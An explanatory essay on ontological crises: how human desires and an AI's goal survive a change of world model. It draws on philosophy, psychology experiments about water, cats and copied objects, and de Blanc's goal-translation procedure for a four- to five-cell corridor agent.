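Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI, argues that people face the same problem as de Blanc's machines. He imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its goal refers to the everyday objects that make up its world model. A prankster then replaces that model with one based on modern particle physics. The program crashes because the goal requires a list of objects with shapes and colors, which the new model doesn't provide.

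Wei Dai thinks people's everyday models resemble the robot's. These models divide the world into oneself, other people and "dumb matter", and represent someone's pain as a sort of label attached to that person. Physics contains no such labels, but people still function after learning it because they keep their old models and values and consult the new theory only for particular purposes. A father can comfort a crying child without first deciding which movements of particles amount to pain. Wei Dai finds this approach clever, but doubts it would still work if people had huge numbers of copies of themselves or merged into group minds.

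He also disputes that losing one's faith, which LessWrong gives as a clear human example, is a severe ontological crisis. He argues that a world of people and matter can be seen as a world of gods, people and matter with the number of gods set to zero, and that both are very unlike a world of particles. Others reply that the change is enormous for someone who thinks things are right only because God wants them.

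The two sides measure the size of an ontology shift differently. One considers how many kinds of thing the shift replaces, and the other considers whether it removes the one kind on which a person's other values depend. The discovery that apples consist of atoms replaced many kinds of thing, but it didn't make anyone stop wanting to eat apples. Losing belief in God changes far fewer kinds, but it devastates some believers because their other values depend on God.

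### Three ways to repair a desire

When a person's new world model no longer contains something they desired, they can drop the desire, reinterpret it or confine it. Reinterpreting it means looking for something in the new model that has whatever made the old thing matter. Confining it means still using the old concept where it works, while admitting that it is not strictly accurate.

Dropping a desire is simple, and it may be enough for a child who wanted to meet the tooth fairy. But the believer in ancestral ghosts could lose much more, because she might also give up honesty.

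Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the risks of AI, recommends reinterpretation in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*. He imagines that people value warmth for its own sake and want the outside world to be warm. Scientists then prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Yudkowsky thinks it makes more sense to conclude that heat has parts than to despair that there is no heat, only particles bumping into one another. In his view, if one thing turns out to consist of another, people should by default feel about the second as they felt about the first, so they would still prefer a warm summer to a cold winter.

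Yudkowsky presents this as advice, not as a discovery. But he points out that people who say "There is really no such thing as heat!" are also giving advice, since they assume that only fundamental things deserve to be valued, and physics doesn't support that assumption.

The advice needs an exception for desires that grew out of a false theory. Someone might have believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and decided that this fluid made warmth good. On learning that caloric doesn't exist, she could look for the nearest thing to it, perhaps electricity, but that would be a poor substitute for a warm room. Yudkowsky suggests going back to the feeling she had before she adopted the theory and attaching it to what heat really is. He treats the belief that goodness is whatever God wants the same way. A person who loses this belief can despair, look for the closest thing to God, or return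 to the feelings she had used God to explain and ask how they apply to the world as she now understands it. He expects most people to find the last option the most appealing.

The man who keeps a chair by the fire for his grandfather's ghost could do this too. He presumably loved his grandfather long before he heard any footsteps, so a memorial would preserve what made the ghost matter to him.

Going back this far can be risky, because people sometimes reach good values through factual mistakes. Yudkowsky notes that Christian theology seems to have helped cause opposition to slavery. If that theology is false, someone who rejected every conviction that a false belief helped produce, and started again from raw feeling, might never return to a belief in equal rights.

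Consistency does not settle the choice either, because both someone who has stopped caring about warmth and someone who values the motion of particles are consistent. Yudkowsky addresses his argument to people who are still confused, and he hopes they will agree that ending up valuing nothing isn't very sensible.

Confining a desire to a person's own world model works for concepts that are reliable in familiar cases and break down in strange ones. A woman who wants to be alive next year knows what she wants, unless someone offers to copy her. She can keep the desire and admit that it doesn't clearly apply to copies. If Wei Dai is right, this is roughly how people already cope with physics. It would not help the believer in ghosts, because that concept doesn't work even in familiar cases. If someone does offer to copy the woman, she will still have to reinterpret her desire.

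### What a fully informed person would want

Some philosophers propose more generally that the right repair is whatever the person would want if she knew all the relevant facts. In 1986 Peter Railton argued that what is good for someone is what he would want his actual self to want if he were fully and vividly informed and made no errors of reasoning. In Railton's example, a traveler named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids.

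Michael Smith gave a similar account of reasons for action in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He stressed that the ideal self is an adviser, not a model to imitate. A squash player who has just lost may be so angry that he would probably hit his opponent if he went over to shake hands. A perfectly rational player would not be angry and could safely shake hands, but would advise the angry one to leave the court.

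This works well for Lonnie, who is mistaken only about how to feel better. It is less clear that it works when the missing fact changes what there is to want. David Sobel objected in 1994 that an informed judge would have to know what many different lives are like from the inside, and that some lives, such as that of an Amish person who has never known any other, depend on not knowing about the alternatives. A judge who had experienced all the options could not know what it was like to live without knowing about them. Similarly, someone who knows that the footsteps are only pipes can't feel what the man by the fire feels when he hears them.

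Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that full information might change a person so much that it would be unclear why her new preferences should have authority over her old ones. A similar idea came up in a LessWrong discussion of the post *Which values are stable under ontology*. One commenter held that a believer who loses her faith is replaced by a different agent, whom the earlier believer would not recognize as a legitimate heir. Another, Thane Ruthenis, answered that religions have an interest in making their followers feel this way, and that the feeling counts for little if the former believer later rejects it. But Rosati's point does not depend on what the later self thinks, because the present believer has to decide whether to take the later self's advice.

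Neither objection addresses the further problem that knowing there are no ghosts does not settle what to do about it. Someone who knew every fact could still have any of Demski's three reactions. Smith thought that fully rational people would converge on the same desires, which would settle the question, but this is a bold assumption, and disputes among well-informed philosophers give it little support. Yudkowsky considers letting one person preview the results of each method of working out people's informed wishes, and reject any method with horrifying results. The difficulty, as he acknowledges, is that the ancient Greeks might have been horrified to learn how little later people would think of a glorious death in battle.

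Full information can still rule things out. No fully informed person would leave food for her ancestors because she was afraid they would go hungry. But full information leaves several repairs open, and a person has to choose among them by some other means.

### Tables do not have to be fundamental

Critics of this view mainly reply that a person can want more tables even if tables are not among the basic ingredients of physics. Yudkowsky similarly argues that it would be silly to tell someone he isn't really wearing socks, only threads woven into the shape of socks, because that is what socks are. Critics therefore see no reason to fear that a more accurate picture of the world will make most of the things people care about disappear.

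Wentworth could agree with almost all of this. He says he cares about people and trees, and not directly about molecules. He asks how someone with only a model of the molecules could tell which of them make up the things he cares about.

For tables, though, the question seems to have an answer before anyone chooses a translation. People who thought matter was continuous would point to the same tables as people who believe in atoms, because both groups recognize tables by sight and touch, not by deducing them from physics. Anyone who translates "table" into the language of particles can check the translation against these judgments, and a translation that leaves out kitchen tables is wrong. So it is too strong to say that there is never a fact about what a person's concepts correspond to in a better model. The claim is more plausible for things that nobody can point to, such as depression,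 and for cases so strange that people disagree about them.

### Refined and eliminated concepts

Better theories refine some concepts and eliminate others. Lewis's rule that a name refers to whatever fits its story closely enough can serve as a rough test of which concepts survive. It has no exact threshold, so some concepts are hard to classify.

The same discovery can refine one concept and eliminate another. When physicists learned that heat was the motion of particles, they kept "heat" and gave up "caloric". People could feel and measure heat, whereas caloric was part of their explanation for it. A desire is much more likely to survive such a discovery if it concerns something a person has dealt with, as the goalkeeper's wish to stop the ball does, than if it concerns her explanation of that thing.

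| What someone wants | What a better theory contains | What happens to the concept |
|---|---|---|
| A gold ring | Element 79 | Refined |
| A warm room | Particles in disordered motion | Refined |
| A friend's company | A person made of cells and atoms | Refined |
| Happy ghosts | Nothing | Eliminated |
| An end to depression | Perhaps only symptoms that reinforce one another | Unclear |
| To hold people responsible for their choices | Choices with earlier causes | Unclear |
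| To survive | A body and brain that someone might one day copy | Clear in ordinary life, unclear for copies |

In 1983 the philosopher Stephen Stich argued that scientific psychology has no use for what common sense says beliefs and desires are about. If he was right, "She wants gold" might be useful to say but would not belong in a scientific explanation of what she does. Thirteen years later he was much more cautious and wrote that the question was still open. His change of mind is a reason to be slow to conclude that a familiar concept such as desire should be abandoned.

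*Which values are stable under ontology* is more pessimistic about how many values will survive. According to the post, human values grew out of rules of thumb for satisfying innate drives, which evolved because they helped people to reproduce. These rules tend to involve limited and messy concepts, which hold up poorly as people come to understand the world better. For example, someone may disapprove of betting and then realize that every action with an uncertain result is a kind of bet. One commenter replies that betting is still a good category, because bets carry a high risk and buying groceries doesn't. That seems right, and it suggests that a concept can lose its place in the theory of rational choice and still be useful for other purposes.

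At the other extreme, Ruthenis argues that real values always survive a change of ontology. A boy who comes home expecting a cake, and learns that his mother was too busy to bake it, still values cake. On this view, a believer who learns that there is no God has made a similar discovery. Another commenter objects that the cake's value to the boy doesn't depend on whether it exists, while religious people think that other things are good because God exists. Ruthenis also suggests that values might be, by definition, whatever survives such a change. That would make the claim true but uninformative, because any value that someone lost would not count as a real one.

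The historical record is better evidence about how societies cope with a new ontology than about how one person would. People did not stop valuing one another when they learned that human beings consist of atoms, which seems to support the optimists. But a commenter in the same discussion points out that medieval people who believed in immortal souls mostly did not change their minds. They died, and later generations used the word "human" for a slightly different concept.

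Nobody has counted how many valued things fall into each group. Nearly everything a person wants in an ordinary week, such as lunch, a warm coat or a call from her brother, probably belongs with gold and tables, because she knows these things from dealing with them. For some people, though, the few eliminated things would include what matters most to them.

Happiness may be the most important of the doubtful cases. *Which values are stable under ontology* suggests that it may not make much sense to someone who fully understands minds, and mentions the Buddhist view that it is an illusion. A commenter replies that happiness is not like the Tooth Fairy, because it is a real ingredient in useful models of human beings. He adds that he doesn't want anyone to model him without it. If other people feel the same, a helper that wants to respect their preferences has to consider which concepts they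 want it to use.

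## What people choose when behavior, makeup and history come apart

Psychologists know more about how people would classify a substitute than about whether they would accept one. Since the 1990s they have asked volunteers whether a liquid that behaves like water but has a different chemical formula is water, and whether a cat that turns out to be a robot is a cat. Fewer studies have offered people copies of things they valued. Their results are harder to reconcile with the role view or the nature view, because people often reject a copy that matches the original in both behavior and makeup.

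### How much H2O there is in water

In 1994 the psychologist Barbara Malt tested whether people call a liquid water because they think it is H2O. Her four experiments, published as *Water is not H2O* (also the title of Weisberg's paper), involved 159 undergraduates. Some students estimated the percentage of H2O in liquids that people call water, and others did the same for liquids that people call something else.

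If people decided what to call water by how much H2O it contained, they might require pure H2O, or they might accept any liquid that was mostly H2O. At the very least, everything they called water should contain more H2O than everything they didn't. Malt's results did not fit even this minimal rule. Tobia, Newman and Knobe report in *Water is and is not H2O* that her students thought tea, which people don't call water, was 91% H2O and salt water only 83%.

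Tea is close to a disguise case, since it has nearly the makeup of water but a different taste, color and use. The linguist Barbara Abbott replied to Malt that tea really is water with impurities, and that people call it "tea" only because that name is more informative. This is a fair point about conversation, since a waiter who called tea "water" would be misleading even if Abbott were right. Malt also found some evidence that "water" has a strict sense that covers only H2O, as well as a looser, more common one.

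Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues (2025), in *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, repeated the study in Italy and added chemists. About 23 people in each group estimated the H2O in each set of liquids:

| Average estimate of H2O | Laypeople | Chemists |
|---|---|---|
| Liquids that people call water | 69% | 96% |
| Liquids that people call something else | 51% | 68% |

The liquids in the second row contained about 76% H2O on average, so the laypeople's estimates were further off. Other participants rated how typical each kind of water was. Laypeople tended to rate waters as more typical the more they mattered in human life (a correlation of 0.87), and these ratings had no detectable connection with the estimates of H2O. Importance in human life was also the best predictor of chemists' ratings, but adding the estimates of H2O improved the prediction slightly.

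The chemists were as willing as other people to call the various waters "a type of water", but more willing to say that the same liquids were "only partly water". Whether they would say pond water is water therefore depends on how the question is worded. This complicates the idea that ordinary speakers leave it to experts to say what water is.

### Cats that turn out to be robots

All but a few of Malt's liquids contained H2O, so her students hardly ever had to judge an impostor. Braisby, Franks and Hampton (1996), in *Essentialism, word use, and concepts*, gave 28 students in London stories about seven kinds: cats, tigers, water, gold, bronze, lemons and oaks. Three of the stories concerned a pet cat called Tibby:

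- Scientists discover that all cats, including Tibby, are robots controlled from Mars. (Putnam invented this example.)
- A vet discovers that Tibby is a robot, although other cats are mammals.
- Scientists discover that cats can't miaow, and that parasites in their fur make the noise.

On Putnam's account, Tibby is still a cat in the first story, because "cat" always referred to whatever those animals were. In the second, she was never a cat. In the third, she is a cat, and people were wrong about what cats do.

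The students nearly always agreed that cats exist, whatever the discovery. They were less consistent about Tibby. After the first story, they usually accepted that she was a cat and that people had wrongly thought she was a mammal, and they accepted the matching statement for about six of the seven kinds. After the second story, they should have rejected the statement every time, but they accepted it for about half of the kinds. So many of them still counted a robot that had passed for a cat as a cat, as someone who went by behavior would.

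Many students also contradicted themselves. In the second story, they gave the same answer to "Tibby is a cat" and "Tibby is not a cat" (each with a further clause) 34% of the time. When Braisby and colleagues repeated the experiment with 37 students and a random order of stories, the figure fell to 20%. Most of those 37 said that nobody could consistently give both statements the same answer. The researchers concluded that a word like "cat" can change its content from one sentence to the next. However, some of the contradictions may have come from the wording. One statement was "Tibby is not a cat, though she is a robot controlled from Mars", and the "though" makes it unclear what someone who marks this false is rejecting.

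### Water in one sense

Tobia, Newman and Knobe let people give both answers at once. They recruited 600 people online and analyzed the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. Each participant read another researcher's description of a Twin Earth case about one substance or animal, then chose among three statements. In the water case, the third statement was that the liquid was water in one sense but "ultimately", considering what it really means to be water, was in another sense not truly water at all.

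| A duplicate with a different makeup | It is one | It is not one | Both, in different senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 6% | 26% | 68% |
| Water | 21% | 25% | 54% |
| Tiger | 21% | 37% | 42% |

When the impostor also looked and behaved differently, between 69% and 81% chose the flat "no". So appearance made a large difference, though under Putnam's account it should make none.

The third statement is longer than the others and lets participants avoid taking sides, which may explain some of its popularity. In a second experiment, 182 people rated the two halves of the statement separately. Those who read about a perfect look-alike gave average ratings of 4.7 and 4.4 on a 7-point scale, where 4 is neutral. These averages show mild agreement with both halves, partly because they combine ratings from people who disagreed with each other.

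The researchers suspected that people choose between the two criteria according to the purpose at hand. They told some of another 456 participants about a university that had to provide students with water for a science test, and others about a town that required approval for home pools of water. People were more inclined to call the Twin Earth liquid water when the town's rule was at issue. The same happened with salmon whose genes a laboratory had altered to make them grow faster. People were readier to call them salmon at a farmers' market than in a laboratory, and 193 graduate students, nearly all from Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale, responded much like the 150 people recruited online. (The story did tell them that the difference was immaterial except for scientific classification, which is a strong hint.)

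These results fit the view of Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon, in *Ambiguous Reference*, that a word for a natural kind sometimes refers by its history and sometimes by a description, depending on the conversation. But in *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023), Toorman, Haukioja and Jylkkä did not find the predicted ambiguity. They gave 600 people stories about newly discovered samples that looked like a familiar kind but had a different deep structure, and used three sets of questions to test whether people counted the samples as members of that kind. The answers were consistent with the view that underlying nature is the only criterion.

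Both teams tested hundreds of people with similar stories, so their results probably differ because they asked the question differently. Tobia and colleagues concede that their participants may have meant that the liquid was water only loosely speaking, or that it was a borderline case, as a man of 5 feet 11 inches is "in a sense" tall. They doubt the first reading because people say similar things about a mother who doesn't love her children, and she is literally a mother. Whether or not the words are ambiguous, few people on either team's account simply call the duplicate water or gold, so the view that these words refer only to surface behavior fits the results poorly.

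The answers also vary between countries. Mazzuca and colleagues describe a study by Edouard Machery and others in which people from ten countries read about a liquid like XYZ. Indonesian and Indian participants were less likely than Americans to classify it by its chemistry. More educated people were more likely to do so, which suggests that people learn at school some of what philosophers took for a universal intuition.

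### Calling it water and wanting it

Asking people what they call something doesn't establish what they want. The thirsty traveler at the oasis could tell an experimenter that XYZ was not water and then drink it. A woman whose jeweler secretly replaced her wedding ring with a copy could learn the truth, keep calling the copy "my ring" for years out of habit, and still pay to get the original back.

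People also risk nothing by applying a label. A participant who says that the Twin Earth metal is gold "in a sense" doesn't have to decide whether to wear it as a wedding ring. What a person wants does sometimes depend on what counts as gold or salmon, as when a contract promises gold or a recipe calls for salmon. Otherwise, what people call something is only loosely linked to whether they want it.

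The pool rule is the most informative of these results about wants. A town presumably regulates pools because children can drown in them, and children can also drown in XYZ. The participants seem to have worked out the rule's purpose and let it decide how they applied the word. This fits the role view, but the participants were interpreting a town's purposes rather than reporting their own.

### The copying machine

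The University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets* describes how Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom tested what children aged 3 to 6 wanted. They showed each child a scientific-looking machine that appeared to copy any object. It was really a conjurer's cabinet, and an accomplice behind a screen slipped in a matching item.

In Hood and Bloom's *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008), some of the children had brought the toy or blanket they slept with every night. A quarter of them refused to let a machine copy it, and most of the others wanted the original back afterward. Children who had brought an ordinary favorite toy were more willing to accept the copy.

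The second study suggests that children reject copies not only because they think the machine has missed something, such as the smell. Hood and Bloom put a metal goblet in the machine and told some 6-year-olds that it was special because it was silver, and others that it had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II. The children who had heard about the silver thought the copy was worth as much as the original, while those who had heard about the Queen often thought it was worth less. Both groups saw the same kind of goblet go through the same machine, so the children apparently trusted it to copy silver but correctly thought it couldn't copy having belonged to the Queen.

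The silver goblet is the only case here in which children valued an object for its makeup, and they were content with another object of the same makeup. The view that people care about what a thing is predicts this. But neither that view nor the view that people care about what a thing does explains the royal goblet.

In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom showed 5- and 6-year-olds a machine that appeared to duplicate a live hamster. The children thought that more of the hamster's physical properties than its memories had been copied. According to Scientific American, about half doubted that the two hamsters shared memories, and about 70% doubted it when the original had a name. A child who preferred the original might therefore think that the copy didn't know her, which would be a difference in the hamster's mind as well as its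 history. Someone who shared the children's doubts might think the same of a copied friend.

### What adults think a perfect copy is worth

Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues (2014), in *Individualism and the Extended-Self*, asked about 240 adults in the United States and India to imagine a machine that made exact copies. Each person considered either a painting by a famous artist, a sweater that had belonged to President Kennedy, a dinosaur bone or a moon rock. They estimated what the original and the copy would sell for, and said how much they would like to own each and whether it belonged in a museum. The researchers combined the answers into one score out of 100.

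| | US: original | US: copy | India: original | India: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 76 | 39 | 70 | 57 |
| Kennedy's sweater | 79 | 29 | 60 | 49 |
| Dinosaur bone | 84 | 44 | 73 | 45 |
| Moon rock | 80 | 49 | 76 | 44 |

Among Americans, the copy of the sweater scored nearly two-thirds lower than the original, although it had the same wool, warmth and fit and differed only in having no connection to Kennedy. Among Indian participants, it scored less than a fifth lower, a difference that could have been chance. They may have known or cared less about Kennedy, so the researchers ran the study again with 609 people and a sweater that had belonged to each participant's favorite living celebrity. This time the Indian participants valued the original more than the copy, but the gap was again larger among Americans. The two groups didn't differ reliably on the bone and the rock.

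Gjersoe and colleagues attribute this to individualism, since Americans put more weight on a connection with a particular person. Whether or not they are right, people in both countries valued things for their history but differed over which kinds of history were worth paying for.

Some of the gap may reflect what participants expected other people to pay. The replication asked only for monetary estimates, and someone who would be happy with a copied moon rock could still correctly guess that it would sell for less at auction. In the first study, participants' ratings of how much they wanted to own the object tracked the prices, so resale value is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

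Newman and Bloom tried to find out which part of a painting's history matters to people. *Art and authenticity* (2012) reports five experiments in which an original object is duplicated, varying the kind of object and how the original and the duplicate came about. They considered two explanations for why people might value an original over a copy: it results from a creative act that the copyist did not perform, and the artist physically touched it. A British Psychological Society summary says that both seem to contribute and that even the closest copy falls short on each. In later work with Daniel Bartels and Rosanna Smith, Newman argued that people see art as an extension of the artist's self. Pacific Standard's *Why Original Artworks Move Us More Than Reproductions* reports that this was not true of mundane objects such as tools.

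Collectors may also be paying for an original's rarity. *The Vanity of Small Differences* raises the question of whether people prefer original art because there is only one of it or because of how it came to exist. Once an object is copied, it is no longer the only one, and the copy has a different history, so most experiments on duplicates cannot separate the two explanations. The silver goblet helps a little, because the children saw that it had a copy too and did not think any less of the copy.

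### Mined and grown diamonds

Something like this experiment happens with real money in the diamond trade. A laboratory-grown diamond is a crystal of carbon, as hard and as brilliant as one from a mine. Jewelers can't tell the two apart by eye. Specialists can, because the stones grow differently and contain different traces of other elements, such as nitrogen, but buyers don't want diamonds for those traces. Unlike the cubic zirconia that disappointed the husband in the earlier example, a laboratory-grown diamond is real diamond.

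In 2025 American shoppers could commonly find a one-carat lab-grown diamond for under $1,000, while a mined stone of similar quality cost several thousand. The discount was around 80%, up from less than 20% about ten years earlier.

The prices show that some people will pay thousands of dollars more for a stone that differs from the cheaper one in almost nothing except where it came from. But the size of the gap doesn't measure how much they value that origin. Buyers did not come to care four times as much about it in ten years. Grown diamonds became cheap mainly because factories learned to make them cheaply and competed with one another.

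People who choose mined diamonds may value the origin only for its effects. Mined diamonds have kept more of their resale value than lab-grown ones. They also cost more than lab-grown diamonds that look the same, so a mined diamond shows anyone who knows what it is that the giver was willing to spend the money. In a survey by The Knot, a wedding-planning company, roughly half of the American couples who married in 2024 had a lab-grown diamond in the engagement ring. For them, it was apparently enough that the stone was a diamond, or that it looked like one, but the purchase doesn't show which.

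### History as something to value

A thing's history is separate from its behavior and makeup. Two goblets can match in every atom even though the Queen owned only one of them. Caring about history also meets the main condition for caring about something definite, because there is a fact about which goblet she owned even if they get mixed up and nobody can ever tell them apart again.

People who imagine a keepsake being secretly swapped for a perfect copy tend to object to the swap itself as well as to being told about it. A role theorist might say that a keepsake's role is to bring back memories, but that doesn't explain the objection to the swap, because the copy would bring them back just as well if the owner didn't know. The theorist could count the keepsake's past as part of its role, but only by using the widest definition of behavior, and under that definition the view no longer excludes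 anything.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave the best-known defense of this kind of attachment in his essay *Rescuing Conservatism*, published posthumously in 2011. He had used the same pencil eraser since he became a lecturer in the 1960s, and its corners had worn down until it was nearly round. He said he would hate to lose it, even if he could replace it with one of exactly the same shape and dingy color.

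Cohen distinguished two attitudes. In *personal* valuing, someone values a thing because of its connection with her, as Cohen valued the eraser, and doesn't expect others to share the attitude. In *particular* valuing, someone values a thing that is good in its own right, such as a painting or an old college building, as the particular thing it is, and not only for how much beauty or use it has. A person who cared only about the amount would destroy a good painting whenever this allowed someone to make a slightly better one. Cohen thought she would be missing something, because valuing a thing partly means wanting that particular thing to continue. He accepted that a sufficiently better replacement could justify destroying the original, though something valuable would still be lost.

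Such attachments need not be superstitious, although that is the usual objection to them. Cohen knew that his eraser contained only rubber, and he still wanted to keep the one he had used. Newman and other psychologists do connect the appeal of celebrity possessions with a belief in "contagion", the idea that some invisible quality of a person rubs off on what he touches. If buyers of Kennedy's sweater believe that, they are wrong, and theirs is a missing-thing case. *The Vanity of Small Differences* argues that contagion effects in art are not clearly irrational, even if they are rooted in magical thinking.

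So people would keep some of their desires for objects with a particular history, and lose others, if their beliefs about the world were accurate. The experiments on duplicates don't distinguish these desires, because nobody asked the participants whether they would still want the sweater if they no longer believed its wool contained an essence.

### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine applies the duplicate case to a whole life. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined that neuroscientists could give a person any experiences she liked. She would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, believing she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick asked whether anyone would want to plug in for life, and expected most people to say no. He gave three reasons. People want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They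 want to be a certain sort of person, and someone in a tank isn't brave or kind. They also want contact with something deeper than a world other people made up.

If the role of a friend or a novel were only to produce an experience, the experience machine could fill that role completely. Refusing to plug in therefore seems to be strong evidence against the narrowest version of the role view.

However, a person who refuses may just prefer the life she has. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by turning the story around. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been in an experience machine all along, by mistake, and could now either stay or go back to a real life they did not remember. He described the real life in different ways:

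- Told nothing about it, 46% chose to stay in the machine.
- Told that they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay.
- Told that they were multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, 50% chose to stay.

If contact with reality mattered as much as Nozick thought, far more of the students in the first and third groups should have left. De Brigard attributed their reluctance to leave to status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are, which would also explain why people are reluctant to enter Nozick's machine.

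The students who stayed may still have cared about reality. A person who has spent her whole life in the machine has friends there, or believes she does, as well as a home and unfinished projects. If Chalmers is right about lifelong simulations, much of that is real, and leaving would mean giving up particular things she values. This is again an attachment to history, which Cohen would not have called a bias. But roughly half of the students were ready to give up everything familiar for a real life they knew nothing about, which is hard to explain if people want only experience.

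Dan Weijers (2014) tried to remove the influence of the status quo on people's answers. When he used a scenario close to Nozick's, 84% of participants refused to connect to the machine. He then described a stranger who had unknowingly been switching between reality and a machine, spending about half his life in each, and asked which would be best for the stranger from now on. Answers split almost evenly. This suggests that attachment to the status quo, or caution about one's own life, explains many of the refusals. It doesn't explain all of them, because many people still chose reality for the stranger even though the machine offered him far more enjoyment.

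Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) compared the experience machine with two pills. Only 29% of their participants would enter the machine, but 53% would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences, and 89% would take one that improved how well they functioned. A pill leaves people among their families and friends, and most participants appear quite willing to have their experience improved as long as they can keep the people it is about.

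### What people seem to track

There are many studies of words for substances and animals and some of keepsakes and art, but almost none that offer participants a substitute for a tool or a person.

| Kind of thing | What the evidence says people track | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Substances | For names, makeup and behavior, in proportions that depend on the question. For value, children accepted new silver in place of old, and buyers of diamonds disagree about origin. | Most studies ask only for a label |
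| Tools | What they do. An original has little or no advantage over a copy. | Few direct tests, and none that hides a change of makeup |
| Keepsakes and art | History, even when makeup and behavior are the same | Rarity and resale value change along with history |
| People | Mind and body, and probably which person it is | Only imaginary cases, or animals |

Most of the evidence about people comes from judgments of identity. Chicago Booth's *Why We'll Invest in a Banksy* reports that people consider whether the brain, body parts and psychology are the same when they decide whether someone is still the same person. Bartels mentions Terri Schiavo, an American woman who spent 15 years in a vegetative state, and says that people would no longer call her the same person because her psychology had changed so much. But her parents went to court to keep her alive, so a judgment that someone is "not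 the same person" evidently does not determine whether others go on caring about her.

None of these experiments varies behavior, makeup and history separately and asks for a price. One that did would have eight conditions, since each of the three could stay the same or change. For a woman's wedding ring, they would include the following:

- Her own ring, undamaged.
- Her own ring, melted into a lump. Only the behavior has changed.
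- A gold copy. Only the history has changed.
- Her own ring after a jeweler has replaced the gold, a few grains at a time over many years, with an alloy that looks and wears the same. Only the makeup has changed, if it is still her ring.
- A copy in that alloy. Makeup and history have both changed.

Let *P*(*b*, *m*, *h*) be the most she would pay for a version with behavior *b*, makeup *m* and history *h*, where 1 means the same as the original and 0 means changed. Then *P*(1, 1, 1) − *P*(1, 1, 0) is what the original history is worth to her when behavior and makeup are unchanged. Similarly, *P*(1, 1, 1) − *P*(1, 0, 1) is what the original makeup is worth to her, which is close to what the swap test measures. The remaining conditions would show whether the value she places on one depends on the others. For example, she might care that her wedding ring is gold but not mind what a copy is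 made of.

Participants would have to use real money. In one standard method, the participant names the most she would pay, and the researchers then draw a price at random. She buys at that price if it is no higher than her limit, so she has no reason to misstate the limit. She would also have to agree never to resell the ring, so that her limit didn't depend on what others think of it. Researchers could run this with rings, bicycles and bottles of water. They could first ask each participant whether the altered thing was still "the ring" or "water", then measure how well her answer predicts the price she names. For friends, they would still have to rely on imagined cases.

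## How a goal can be carried into a new world model

An AI that adopts a new world model faces the difficulty that *The Pointers Problem* describes for human values, and it needs a procedure for translating its goal into the new model.

Each of the three views suggests a way for an AI to carry a goal into a new world model. If people care about what things do, the AI can give each new state the value of the old states that behaved like it. If they care about what things are, it can look for whatever caused the examples its designers showed it. If what they care about is defined only within their own world model, it can keep judging outcomes by that model and ask people about cases the model doesn't cover.

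### Matching states by what they do

The 2011 paper by de Blanc works out the first procedure for simple world models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, perhaps partly at random, and the agent receives an observation that depends only on that state. Two kinds of matrix describe such a model:

- *T*ˣ gives the effects of action *x*. Each column belongs to a current state and lists the probabilities of the next states.
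- *A* gives the observations. Each column belongs to a state and lists the probabilities of what the agent will observe there.

Call the old model 0 and the new one 1. The procedure looks for a map *φ* that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and a reverse map *φ*⁻¹, which need not be an exact inverse. A good pair of maps lets each model simulate the other:

1. The observations agree, so *A*₀*φ* is close to *A*₁, and *A*₁*φ*⁻¹ is close to *A*₀.
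2. The effects of every action agree, so *φ*⁻¹*T*₀ˣ*φ* is close to *T*₁ˣ, and *φT*₁ˣ*φ*⁻¹ is close to *T*₀ˣ.

Under the second condition, the agent can predict an action's result in the new model by translating its situation into the old model, taking the action there and translating the result back. (The paper's formula for the observations multiplies matrices of incompatible sizes, but its text gives this condition.) De Blanc measures closeness by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. A computer starts from random maps and keeps making small changes that reduce the total divergence.

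Once the agent has *φ*, it can translate its goal. If the row of numbers *u* gives the value of each old state, then *uφ* gives the value of each new state.

De Blanc's example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best map from ten runs of the search was this:

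| | New cell 1 (left end) | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 (right end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The observations match almost perfectly. In the five new cells, the translated probability of seeing neither end is 0, 1, 0.999, 1 and 0, and the true values are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 0. The effects of actions match less well, because the old corridor is one cell too short. An agent that steps right from the middle cell will certainly arrive in the fourth. If it predicts this through the old model, it gives only a 36% probability to the fourth cell and 50% to already being at the right end.

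The agent's goal was to stand at the right end, which the old model represents as (0, 0, 0, 1). Multiplying by *φ* gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) in the new model, so the agent still wants to stand at the right end. Almost anyone would call this the correct translation.

Suppose the agent had valued only the third of the four cells, (0, 0, 1, 0). The same map gives (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0), so the fourth of the five cells has full value and the middle cell about half. Since this agent has to step left or right on every turn, it would pace back and forth between those two cells.

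In the old four-cell corridor, the third cell from the left was also the cell next to the right end, but these are different cells in the new five-cell corridor. One person may have wanted the agent in the third cell because it was third from the left, where her name is carved in the floor, and another because it was beside the door at the right end. Both had the goal (0, 0, 1, 0) in the old model, but in the new model their goals should be (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) respectively. No procedure that starts with only the old goal and the two models can satisfy both people.

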